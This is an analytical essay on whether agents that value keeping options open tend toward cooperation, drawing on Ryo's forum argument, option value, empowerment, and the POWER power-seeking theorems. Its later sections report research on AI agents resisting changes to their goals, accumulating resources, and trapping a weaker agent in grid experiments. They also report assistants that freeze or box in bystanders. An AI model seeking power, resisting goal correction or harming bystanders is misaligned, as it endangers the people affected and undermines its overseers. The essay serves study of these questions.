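# Does keeping options open favour cooperation over destruction?

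## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

An agent is anything that acts on goals: a person, a firm, a state, an animal, perhaps a machine. An option is a future state or course of action that an agent can still reach by its own choices. An agent with a long future and imperfect knowledge often gains by keeping options open. A few writers, mostly on internet forums about rationality and artificial intelligence, conclude from this that agents who care about their long-run options will tend to cooperate, because whoever destroys something removes options that more agents wanted kept than wanted removed. The main objection is that destroying is easier than building, so a few destroyers could undo the work of many cooperators. The usual reply is that defended havens can withstand these attacks.

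Few people have defended the whole argument in print, and its most explicit statement is only a few lines in a forum post. The closest academic argument is probably in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024), which argues from evolutionary pressure rather than from keeping options open. The parts of the argument are much better studied. Economists have written at length on the value of waiting and on fighting where no law applies, political scientists on attack and defence, and biologists on how cooperation evolves.

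### Ryo's statement of the claim

A writer who posts as Ryo on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, states the claim explicitly in "Cooperation is optimal, with weaker agents too" (18 April 2024), a post listed on the forum's *Superrationality* page. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's term for reasoning in a symmetric game as if your own choice also determined the other player's. Ryo extends the idea to agents of unequal strength and proposes an alliance, called super-coordination, whose members treat weaker agents well so that stronger members will do the same for them.

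Ryo asks why powerful agents with different goals would join together. If they grouped themselves by goals and fought for supremacy, only one side could win, and any given agent would probably be on a losing side. Ryo argues that most agents would gain a larger share through open-endedness, which Ryo equates with the growth of options. This leads to the central claim that destroying options "will always go against more potential agents".

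Ryo allows one exception, for destruction that increases options in the long run, as apoptosis (programmed cell death) does for a body. Ryo answers the objection that destruction is easier than construction with "safe islands of bloom" and an industry focused on defence. These would keep the gap between the alliance and its destructive rivals from growing too large. The alliance might have to spend heavily against those rivals for a while, and it would also stop any one party from becoming strong enough to dominate everybody.

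The word "always" in the central sentence is hard to reconcile with the exception. Nearly every conqueror can claim that his destruction will eventually open more options than it closes, and nobody can show that he is wrong without some way to forecast and measure options. The defensible version is that destruction *usually* goes against more agents. The word "potential" is also a difficulty. Agents who do not exist yet, or who live too far away to know of the destruction, may have a stake in what is destroyed but cannot help to save it, so counting them makes the majority against destruction larger but no more able to stop it.

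The answer about islands and industry concedes a gap but gives no estimate of its size or of what closing it would take. In the LessWrong replies collected as *All of Ryo's Comments + Replies*, Ryo agreed that complete selfishness might or might not win a race to grow, suggested that the alliance should therefore put growth and power first, and accepted that the idea needed more concrete and empirical work.

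### Options, open-endedness and contested environments

A farmer with a sack of seed grain in January can eat it or keep it for planting. Eating it rules out planting, while keeping it leaves him free to do either later. If he expects to learn by March whether the river will flood his field, keeping the grain has extra value because he can decide once he knows. Economists call this extra value option value. It depends on the prospect of learning something, so a farmer who already knew what the river would do would gain nothing by waiting. Two families who want to plant the same field face a different problem, because either can plant it only by keeping the other out. Options like these are rival, and adding up what everybody would like to do then overstates what they can all do together.

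Counting options is also not straightforward. In a companion post, *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, Ryo wants to count only states that differ in quality. For example, the string 0123456789 has more diversity than 1010101010, and black is further from white than grey is. Ryo also grants that an agent may sometimes need fewer options to avoid being unable to choose. Ryo proposes testing whether an option gives more options to the greatest number of beings. This is a standard for what is good for everyone, and an agent can care a great deal about its own options without accepting it.

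In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended to an observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. A good cook roughly fits this definition for her regular customers. Her dishes are novel because the customers guess worse the further ahead they try to predict, and learnable because each meal they have eaten helps them guess a little better. A canteen with a fixed weekly menu soon stops being novel because its customers learn the menu.

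The formal version rests on the observer's errors of prediction. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error in predicting the item that appears at time T from everything seen up to an earlier time t, and E for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. With knowledge frozen at t, something harder to predict is always on the way.
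- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer history makes the same future item easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues use a noisy television to show why both conditions are necessary. If the set shows uniform random noise, the viewer eventually learns the pattern of the noise as well as anyone can, and novelty stops. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next, so the sequence is not learnable. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. An engineering student may find a series of aircraft designs both new and instructive. The same designs may be new to a mouse, which cannot learn from them, and familiar to an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace. The period considered matters as well. AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks,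 produced novelty for about a month before levelling off, so it is open-ended only over that period.

This definition does not require anyone to preserve anything. A process could meet both conditions even if each new product destroyed the previous one, as long as the observer remembered enough to keep learning. The definition does not require cooperation either. Hughes and colleagues' leading example is AlphaGo, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go through self-play, and one side wins at Go only if the other loses. An arms race with steadily more ingenious weapons might also qualify. So even if agents benefit from open-endedness, it takes a separate argument to show that they benefit from one another's options.

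Ryo uses the term more loosely, to mean an unbounded increase in complexity like the one biologists see in evolution. Whether evolution has such a tendency is disputed. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, discusses the hypothesis that the most complex products of open-ended evolution tend to grow more complex with time, and notes that this apparently simple statement has caused much confusion. Even if the hypothesis is right, a lineage can become more complex by becoming a better predator.

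A contested environment is a setting in which several agents can damage or seize what the others hold and no authority stops them. A refrigerator in a shared student house is a mild case. Anyone can eat anyone else's food, the landlord doesn't intervene, and the tenants spend some of their effort on labels, hiding places and retaliation. In economics, Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above, and distinguishes it from chaos. In its model, each contestant divides its effort between producing and fighting, and under some conditions the result is a stable, if fragile, order. The definition used here includes damage as well as seizure because Ryo's claim must also hold when agents destroy what they have no hope of keeping.

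### The four premises

The argument needs four premises, which can fail separately:

1. Agents with long horizons value options.
2. Destruction costs more agents than it benefits.
3. The agents who stand to lose will therefore side with preservation.
4. Havens and defence can offset the ease of destruction.

For example, three thousand people in a town use a bridge to reach their fields, the market and the next valley. A ferryman lost his trade when the bridge opened and would be glad to see it fall.

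It is easy to accept that the townspeople value what the bridge lets them do. Some forum writers claim much more. *In the infinite game there is no win condition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats optionality and choice as the very thing that is good for agents. The argument doesn't need this stronger claim, since an agent may want options only as a means to whatever else it wants. But the ferryman values options too, and his own would grow if the bridge fell. A preference for a wide choice of futures does not by itself determine whose futures an agent cares about. The same gap appears in technical work on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its own future states.

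The ferryman is outnumbered three thousand to one, which is the kind of case Ryo has in mind. In other cases, more people may favour destroying the bridge. If an army is marching up the far bank, the townspeople may cut the bridge themselves, and Ryo's exception for destruction that saves options in the long run would cover them. If the bridge carries only one rich family's trade, destroying it may benefit more people than it hurts. Counting people also doesn't show how much each person gains or loses, or how much each can do about it.

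The weakest step is probably the "therefore" in the premise about taking sides. Suppose all three thousand want the bridge to stand. A night on watch is cold and dangerous, and one more watchman makes little difference, so each household would rather its neighbours went. The ferryman has no such difficulty, because the whole gain from the fire is his. A majority with a common interest may still fail to act on it, and each member's share of the loss may shrink as the majority grows. Ryo's alliance is meant to solve this problem, so the argument that agents will join it cannot assume that the alliance exists.

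Even writers who hope for a peaceful outcome have doubts about havens. In a LessWrong discussion, *gradual paths to collective flourishing*, one participant asks whether attacking is so easy in some domains that defence is practically impossible. If so, communities would have to agree on mutual restraint, keep certain technologies from appearing, or hand the necessary power to a central authority. Each remedy gives up some options to save others, and a central authority comes close to the domination that Ryo's alliance is supposed to prevent.

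### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

People who say that destruction has the advantage may be comparing the resources needed to destroy something with those needed to build or protect it, or the difficulty of seizing it with that of holding it. These comparisons can give different answers for the same bridge.

In an invented example, a town's bridge took 10,000 days of labour to build, and a skilled person can bring it down with ten, a gap of a thousand to one. *The Great Asymmetry*, Stephen Jay Gould's 1998 essay in *Science*, describes this kind of gap, saying that complex systems grow only by laborious steps while destruction can take a minute fraction of the building time. The gap shows how much the town loses if the bridge falls, but not how likely it is to fall, because the ten days assume that nobody tries to stop the destruction.

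A neighbouring lord who wants the tolls must seize the bridge intact. He has to drive off the garrison and then hold the bridge against a town that wants it back, so a weapon that made the capture easy may make the recapture easy as well. Political scientists study this contest between seizing and holding as the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) reports that a large body of past work has concluded that wars are more likely when offence has the advantage, partly because states that want nothing from their neighbours may attack out of fear. None of this follows from the thousand-to-one ratio, because a stone bridge and a wooden one may be equally hard to capture even though the wooden one is far cheaper to replace.

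To destroy the bridge, the ferryman does not need to hold anything. He has to reach the piers only once, while the town has to keep him away every night. Two watchmen take 730 days of labour a year, many times the ten days he would need on an unguarded bridge. A successful watch would still save labour if the bridge would otherwise fall once in ten years, because rebuilding alone would take an average of 1,000 days a year. If it would otherwise fall once in twenty years, rebuilding would average 500 days a year, less than the watch takes. The watch also makes the attack harder for the ferryman, who must now expect a fight, may need to hire a gang, and faces the gallows if he fails.

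A safe haven is a place, group or store of assets that attackers cannot destroy without spending more than they are willing to. The islands in Ryo's reply have to meet that standard, and whether they do depends on the attacker's motives as well as the islands' defences. The ferryman will not spend more on the fire than his old trade was worth to him, but someone who simply hates the town may spend everything he has.

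## Does a wish to keep options open stop an agent from destroying things?

The claim that agents who value options avoid destroying things is easiest to defend when waiting carries no risk of attack. An example is a landowner deciding whether to clear a forest that nobody else wants. Even in this case, the claim holds only under certain conditions.

### When waiting beats clearing

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to do something irreversible than a comparison of average values would suggest. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

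Suppose a merchant will pay the landowner 6 for the timber now or 5 next year. The standing forest is equally likely to be worth 10 to her, perhaps because it protects the water in her well, or nothing. Its average value is 5, so an owner who looked only at averages would take the 6. But if a survey will reveal the true value by next year, she can keep the forest if it is worth 10 and sell the timber for 5 if it is worth nothing. Waiting is then worth (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, which is more than she gets by clearing now. Without a survey, she will know no more next year than she does today, so waiting is worth only 5, whether she keeps the forest or clears it late, and she should clear it now.

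A poor survey would not change the landowner's mind. If it gives the right answer with probability q and she follows it, waiting is worth 2.5 + 5q, so a survey that is right less than 70% of the time is not worth the delay. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites I. J. Good's related theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent who maximises expected utility. The landowner's information isn't free, because the timber loses 1 in price while she waits.

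The effect also depends on the clearing being irreversible. If she could regrow the forest next year for a fee of 1, she would sell the timber now for 6 and still have an even chance of a forest worth 9 after the fee. Together these are worth 10.5 on average, so she would have no reason to wait. Owners have this reason to be careful only with things that are hard to replace.

Finally, the 10 is what the forest is worth to the landowner herself. If the forest's only benefit is to protect a village downstream, and she doesn't care about the village, the survey's result wouldn't change her decision, so she clears the forest at once. Option value gives an agent a reason to spare the things it may later want, which may be far fewer than the things everyone else wants.

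### Two measures of what an agent can do

The forest example works because every outcome has a price. Two measures try to score an agent's options without knowing what the agent wants.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the state that follows some steps later. For a single step, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, write it as

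empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

Here A is the action, S′ is the agent's sensor reading afterwards, and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that reading. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution p(a) over the agent's actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

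For example, someone who must leave a hallway by one of four doors, each leading to a different room, has an empowerment of 2 bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. If only one door opens, empowerment falls to zero. A lamp switch that always works gives 1 bit, and one that does the opposite of what the user intends one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log₂ N bits, and calls empowerment a measure of possibility rather than reward.

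An agent loses no empowerment by destroying something it would never have perceived, because the formula uses the agent's own sensors. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, describes it as intended to measure an agent's influence on its environment and how much of that influence the agent can perceive.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, propose a different measure, which they write in capitals as POWER. It is the average value an agent could get from a state, taken over many goals it might have:

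POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

A goal here is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change its starting state, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E is the average over reward functions.

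If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state that gives a free choice between two places to stay has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With n such places, all one step away, POWER is n/(n + 1). Destroying one place out of two lowers POWER by 1/6, while destroying one out of a hundred lowers it by about 0.0001. Empowerment falls by 1 bit when the agent destroys one state out of two, but by only about 0.014 bits when it destroys one out of a hundred. On both measures, an agent with plenty of options has very little reason to spare any particular one.

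A longer horizon changes this less than one might expect. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER for simulated agents in small grid mazes. A short-sighted agent had the most POWER at junctions, wherever they were, and the least at dead ends. When Harris made the agent more far-sighted, its POWER rose overall, but only a few cells near the middle of the maze had the highest values. A far-sighted agent may guard those few places carefully and care much less about the rest.

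Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits such problems better than empowerment does. Calculating empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look, and in one of their examples the result depends on whether that number is even or odd. Empowerment also counts end states, so two situations can score the same even if one gives the agent more control over the path. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that covers the whole path, the kind of fix Turner and colleagues had suggested.

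Both measures can still overstate an agent's power. Some choice of ticket would win the lottery, but few people would say that a buyer has the power to win it. Turner and colleagues therefore define another version of POWER that counts only what the agent knows how to do.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

A traveller reaches a fork where the left road leads to one inn and the right road leads to two. The traveller will settle in one of the inns for good and is patient enough that the length of the journey doesn't matter. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the inns, and in four of them the best inn is on the right road. So for most goals of this kind, the traveller should take the road with more options.

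Turner and colleagues prove a general form of this for any reward function, considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the options down one road include a relabelled copy of the options down the other, at least as many shuffles favour the larger road as favour the smaller. The words "tend to" in the paper's title refer to this comparison.

The proof assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always acts optimally, and an environment with the right symmetries. One version of the result holds at every discount rate, but Turner and colleagues say the symmetries it requires are hard to satisfy. Another version covers many more environments, but applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues also caution that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state, and that trained agents rarely act optimally.

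A wish to keep options open most clearly discourages an agent from destroying itself. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive. Turner and colleagues also mention a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase at once would only remove options, so optimal behaviour tends to avoid doing so. The vase example is probably the closest that formal work on POWER comes to showing that a wish for options protects things.

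But the robot in this model already knows its reward function and does what that function favours, so if it wants the vase broken, it will break it. It doesn't spare the vase in case it wants it later, whereas the landowner waits because she doesn't yet know what the forest is worth. In the robot's case only the observer is uncertain, and the theorem describes what the observer should expect if every shuffle of the rewards is equally likely.

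Seeking more POWER isn't always the best choice either. In another example by Turner and colleagues, a road north leads to a junction with three possible resting places, and a road northeast leads to a junction with two of the same three. The northern junction has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. Yet the northern road is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, because it is the longer route to the two places that both roads reach.

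Turner and colleagues conjecture from their results that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them. This goes beyond what they proved, but it shows how easily one can use the same mathematics to argue against expecting restraint.

### The optionality thesis

The optionality thesis, a recent argument from online discussions of AI, holds that a wish to keep options open would discourage an agent from destroying things. It was made with advanced AI in mind, but would apply to any agent that expects to exist for a very long time, can change its own goals, and cannot predict what it will need. For such an agent, closing off futures early would usually be a mistake, so it should be slow to do anything irreversible. It should also leave other independent agents in place, because they may produce things it could not have invented,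 and avoid forcing them onto particular paths. Humans would have no special protection and would be safe only while they opened more futures than they closed.

The proponent admits three serious limits:

- *Measurement.* Nobody knows how to count the futures that remain open. Stand-ins such as biological or cultural diversity are available, but an agent could raise the score without preserving what the score is meant to track.
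- *Defection.* If most agents follow the rule and one powerful agent ignores it, the one that ignores it might come to dominate.
- *Self-modification.* An agent that can rewrite itself will keep the rule only if it continues to find the rule useful. The proponent hopes that capable agents would, but has no proof.

Measurement is the most damaging of these problems for a single agent, because the thesis permits intervention when inaction would close off more futures than action. Without a way to compare the two, an agent can abuse this permission as easily as Ryo's exception for destruction that has long-term benefits.

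### From valuing options to sparing things

An agent that values its options may still destroy things, because people keep options in order to use them. A farmer who saves seed grain through the winter eventually plants it or eats it. In a reply to a reader, Harris suggests that an agent with a single fixed goal would first gather POWER and then use it up, with none left once it reached the goal. (In Turner and colleagues' example, a dead end still scores 1/2, so "as little as possible" would be more accurate than "none".) Harris offers this as a hypothesis that experiments could test. If it is right, the agent's restraint lasts only while it is gathering POWER. The reader had also pointed out that babies are more powerful than adults by a raw count of options, and Harris agreed.

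Keeping options open also takes resources. If the landowner must pay 2 for a fire watch until the survey arrives, waiting is worth 5.5 instead of 7.5, and she should clear the forest now. With these numbers, she should wait only if protecting the forest costs less than 1.5. The more things an agent tries to keep, the more resources it must spend protecting them.

An agent that is already fairly sure what it wants gains little from waiting. Let p be the landowner's probability that the forest is worth 10. With a perfect survey and no fire watch, waiting is worth 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, which exceeds 6 only when p is above 0.2. An owner who is 90% sure that the forest is worthless should clear it, even though clearing is irreversible and the survey would reveal the forest's value.

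The optionality thesis is meant to avoid this by assuming that an agent's own goals may change. But there is some reason to expect agents to resist such changes. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, reports that Dmitri Gallow, assuming very little about an agent's goals, found tendencies to preserve options, to preserve current goals and to leave less to chance. An agent that protects its current goals removes much of the uncertainty that made options worth keeping.

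Clearing a forest can also open more options than it closes. If the standing forest has two possible uses and the cleared land would have three, the formula for POWER gives 2/3 for the forest and 3/4 for the cleared land. Salge and colleagues quote a rule by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". Someone who followed it would fell the forest whenever that raised the total. In their experiments, Salge and colleagues let an agent driven by empowerment alter a three-dimensional world of blocks. The agent reshaped the world to suit itself, and agents with different bodies produced recognisably different worlds, but the calculation took no account of whether the changes would suit anyone else.

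An agent can destroy things in one place to get resources for improving another. Thorstad describes an early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which a universe has several regions, each made up of bits that are fresh, spent or ruined. The agent gains a unit of energy by ruining a fresh bit, and can use a unit of energy to restore a spent one. Suppose it values a fresh bit at home at 1 and a fresh bit in the forest at 0.2. Ruining a fresh bit in the forest then loses it 0.2 but provides the energy to gain 1 at home. It therefore keeps ruining fresh bits in the forest as long as there are spent bits at home to restore, even though it cares about the forest. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and remarks that he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He also notes that if the regions were weighted differently, the agent would move resources from home to the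 forest instead. How the agent treats the forest depends on how much it cares about the forest, which a general wish for options doesn't determine.

### How much can option-seeking predict?

Tarsney defends part of the idea that power is useful for most goals. He treats an agent's options as a set of lotteries, each of which gives a probability to every final outcome. If one choice leaves open every lottery that another does, and at least one more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to prefer the larger set, because it can never do worse with that set and for some goals it does better. Information fits this pattern when it is free, and so does survival if the agent could stay alive, do nothing, and get the same result as if it had died.

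In most real choices, neither action's set of lotteries contains the other's, because each action rules out something that the other would have left open. The landowner cannot grow wheat on the land this summer if she spares the forest, and she cannot walk among the old trees if she clears it, so this comparison does not rank the two actions.

Tarsney proves that no measure that ranks every pair of choices can predict which choice a random agent is likelier to make without further information about its goals. The proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards, and an example with four shows the idea. One choice lets the agent rule out a single outcome and leaves each of the other three with a chance of 1/3. The alternative lets it raise one outcome to a chance of 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one is certain to get what it wants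 if it rules out the bad one, but has only a 5/6 chance under the alternative. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it under the first choice and a 1/2 chance under the alternative. Easily pleased agents and demanding agents therefore want different kinds of power, and counting options cannot settle which kind is greater without information about how such agents' goals arise.

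Tarsney argues that the convergence claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any goal would benefit from that much control, and an agent might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. This does not support the case for restraint, because the claim is most informative when an agent has a great deal to gain from taking control. It may predict very little in a crowded world where nobody can hope for such control, and where pursuing power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life.

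Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to using these theorems to argue that AI agents will disempower humanity. His objections weaken the hopeful argument just as much. He argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent reach its goals. Money would help with many of his own goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Similarly, an agent may find options useful but still not give up what it wants most in order to keep them.

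Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by shuffling rewards. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and no other state at more than 2. Most shuffles of these values would favour staying on, but the agent will shut itself down, because it acts on the values it has. Turner and colleagues' count would predict its behaviour only if its values could easily have come out differently, and that depends on how it learned them. For the same reason, the fact that most conceivable goals favour sparing a forest is little reassurance that a person brought up to hate trees will spare it.

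The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and value them about equally, but points out that this reply abandons the counting argument. Similarly, a forest might count as one state or as thousands of distinct arrangements of trees, and the choice can determine whether the theorem implies that most reward functions favour keeping it.

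Thorstad reports one argument of Gallow's that supports restraint. Disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. But Gallow adds that an agent can tend to preserve its options without tending to maximise the chance that they last. Other agents can also use up or block the options an agent already has, so whether it gains more than it loses from their presence depends on what they want and what they can do.

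## What happens when several agents want options in the same world?

Some options are rival, such as planting a field that two families both want. Others are shared, such as a method of grafting fruit trees, which a farmer can copy from a neighbour without taking anything away. An agent with neighbours usually loses some rival options and gains some shared ones, and the case for cooperation depends on how the losses compare with the gains.

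The formula for POWER gives a rough idea of how one agent's arrival affects another's options. A farmer alone in a valley who can settle at any of four farmsteads has a POWER of 4/5. If a newcomer occupies two of them, her POWER falls to 2/3. If he also brings three trades that anyone can learn and live by, she has five options and a POWER of 5/6, slightly more than she had alone. With two trades she would break even, and with one she would be worse off. So she gains from the newcomer only if he opens more options for her than he occupies.

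But she would do even better by learning the three trades and keeping all four farmsteads, which would give her a POWER of 7/8. Shared options give her a reason to want the newcomer alive and inventive, but not to let him have land unless he needs it to go on inventing. She keeps any trade she has already learned if he dies, so only the prospect of further inventions protects him.

Most real situations lie somewhere between constant-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the others lose, and games in which every player receives the same payoff. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a post on the technical AI safety site Alignment Forum, reports that earlier work by the same writers proved that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, meaning roughly that the players cannot all have a lot of it at once. For games in which every player receives the same payoff, they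 had only a partial result, which suggested the opposite.

Rules can also turn an option that several agents could share into one that only one of them can have. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010), a survey of how competing firms time their investments, describes a model by Weeds in which two firms race for a patent. Both could have used the discovery, but the first to succeed gets the exclusive right and the other gets nothing. The race also begins sooner than a planner in charge of both laboratories would choose.

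### Two agents on a grid

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) extended POWER to two agents, H and A, which stand for a human and a powerful AI. What H can get from a state now depends on what A does, which complicates the extension. Assuming that each agent responds as well as possible to the other doesn't fully solve this, because many games have several such outcomes and POWER would depend on which one the analyst picked.

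Harris and his co-author avoid this problem by training the agents one after the other. For each of many randomly drawn pairs of reward functions, H first learns the best way to behave while A moves at random. They then freeze H's behaviour and let A learn the best response to it. H's POWER follows the single-agent formula with two changes. The average runs over the pairs of reward functions, and the value of a state is the reward H collects from there when both agents follow their learned behaviour. This need not be the best result H could achieve, because H learned its behaviour while A was still moving at random. A's POWER has the same form.

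The first world was a three-by-three grid. The two agents could stand on any cells, including the same one, so there were 81 joint states. Each agent's reward in each joint state was a random number between 0 and 1. Neither agent could block the other, but each move by A changed which rewards H could reach.

When the two agents had identical rewards, their POWER was identical in every state, a correlation of 1. H had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.9206) than with the positions reversed (0.9139). Because A was more capable and shared H's goals, H gained more from A's freedom of movement than from its own.

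When the agents' rewards were independent, the correlation between their POWER fell to about −0.5. States that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though their goals were unrelated. H now had the most POWER when it stood in the centre and A was stuck in a corner.

However, the harm ran only from A to H. A's POWER depended on its own position and hardly at all on H's, because A could exploit H's fixed habits from almost anywhere. H, the weaker agent, would have gained from confining A, but A had little to gain from either confining H or keeping it free. The negative correlation therefore measures the agents' disagreement about which states are good, which does not by itself mean they would fight.

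The experimenters mixed the two cases to find out how much the goals must overlap before this conflict disappears. They gave both agents the same rewards with probability β and otherwise drew the rewards independently, so β is the correlation between the rewards. The correlation in POWER stayed negative until β reached about 0.2. That threshold is specific to this grid and this way of mixing, and a different way of mixing could change it considerably. An average correlation can also hide a disaster, because if A's favourite states happen to be the worst ones for H, A will head for them however well the two agree elsewhere.

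### When one agent can block another

The follow-up used a maze with 31 open cells, which gives two agents 961 joint states, and kept the rewards independent. Harris and simonsdsuo then added a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell, so one could block the other. They tested the rule with short-sighted agents (discount rate γ = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99).

| | Agents can overlap | Agents can block each other |
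|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The figures are correlations between the two agents' POWER. Blocking slightly reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost POWER when they stood side by side, so both did better apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. One corridor in the maze was a dead end, and A had its highest POWER exactly where it could shut H inside. The advantage of doing so appeared fairly abruptly, somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised the experimenters.

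Far-sighted agents conflicted less than short-sighted ones when agents could not obstruct each other. When they could, the difference vanished, because only far-sighted agents could see the benefit of trapping a neighbour. This complicates the view that a long horizon makes agents considerate.

The evidence is thin. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study, and they tried only rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real rewards are rarer and more unequal. The most serious limitation is probably that H's behaviour is fixed, since a person who found the corridor dangerous would stop going there. Harris has defended the setup as a limiting case, in which one side learns so much faster that the other seems to stand still, and agrees that it fits less extreme cases badly. The setup also doesn't cover agents that cannot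 tell what the other is doing. A reader pointed out that two builders who want exactly the same house might still arm themselves, each fearing that the house would go wrong without him, and Harris replied that the model had little to offer on this question.

### Helping one agent at another's expense

An agent might also look after somebody else's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent that does this for one person also does it for others. Their worlds are five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal, score a point and receive a new goal, while an assistant learns to help the user. The assistant is neither rewarded nor penalised in training for what happens to the bystander.

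They measured a form of empowerment based on the actions an agent actually takes rather than on everything it could do, and they looked three steps ahead. They added this up over each run, giving later steps less weight. They counted the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total was lower than with an assistant that moved at random.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, and others to infer the goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

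| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stayed on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander boxed into a corner because the user never needed anything there. When assistants pursuing the user's inferred goal could freeze the bystander for three steps, they did so whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that such an assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their calculation already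 assumed that it moved at random.

The 96% figure is striking, but the middle of the table is harder to interpret because the definition counts any fall, however small. An assistant whose side effects were as likely to help the bystander as to hurt it would score about 50%, and five of the eight figures are between 43% and 61%. The layouts weren't a neutral sample either, since the program that generated them always started the user where boxes could trap it. The large gaps between the two columns are better evidence. In the last two rows, the amount of harm differed greatly depending on the objective, even though the layouts and abilities were the same.

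Their theorem gives a condition for harm. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ, compared with what a random assistant would do. Let η be the number of extra trade-offs that the trained assistant makes over a run, with later ones counting for less. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander ends up worse off whenever

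ηδ > ε.

If the assistant makes ten extra trade-offs that each take 0.3 bits from the bystander, and its other behaviour gives back at most 2 bits, the bystander loses at least 1 bit. This is little more than arithmetic, and it doesn't predict how many trade-offs a given assistant will make. It is useful because it separates opportunity from behaviour. Having many chances to harm the bystander does no damage if the assistant seldom takes them.

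The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which the agents had to fetch a key before entering a goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also scored more points, but the user scored significantly fewer. In one layout that the researchers examined closely, both were still better off than with a random assistant, so the user there lost only part of the benefit of being helped.

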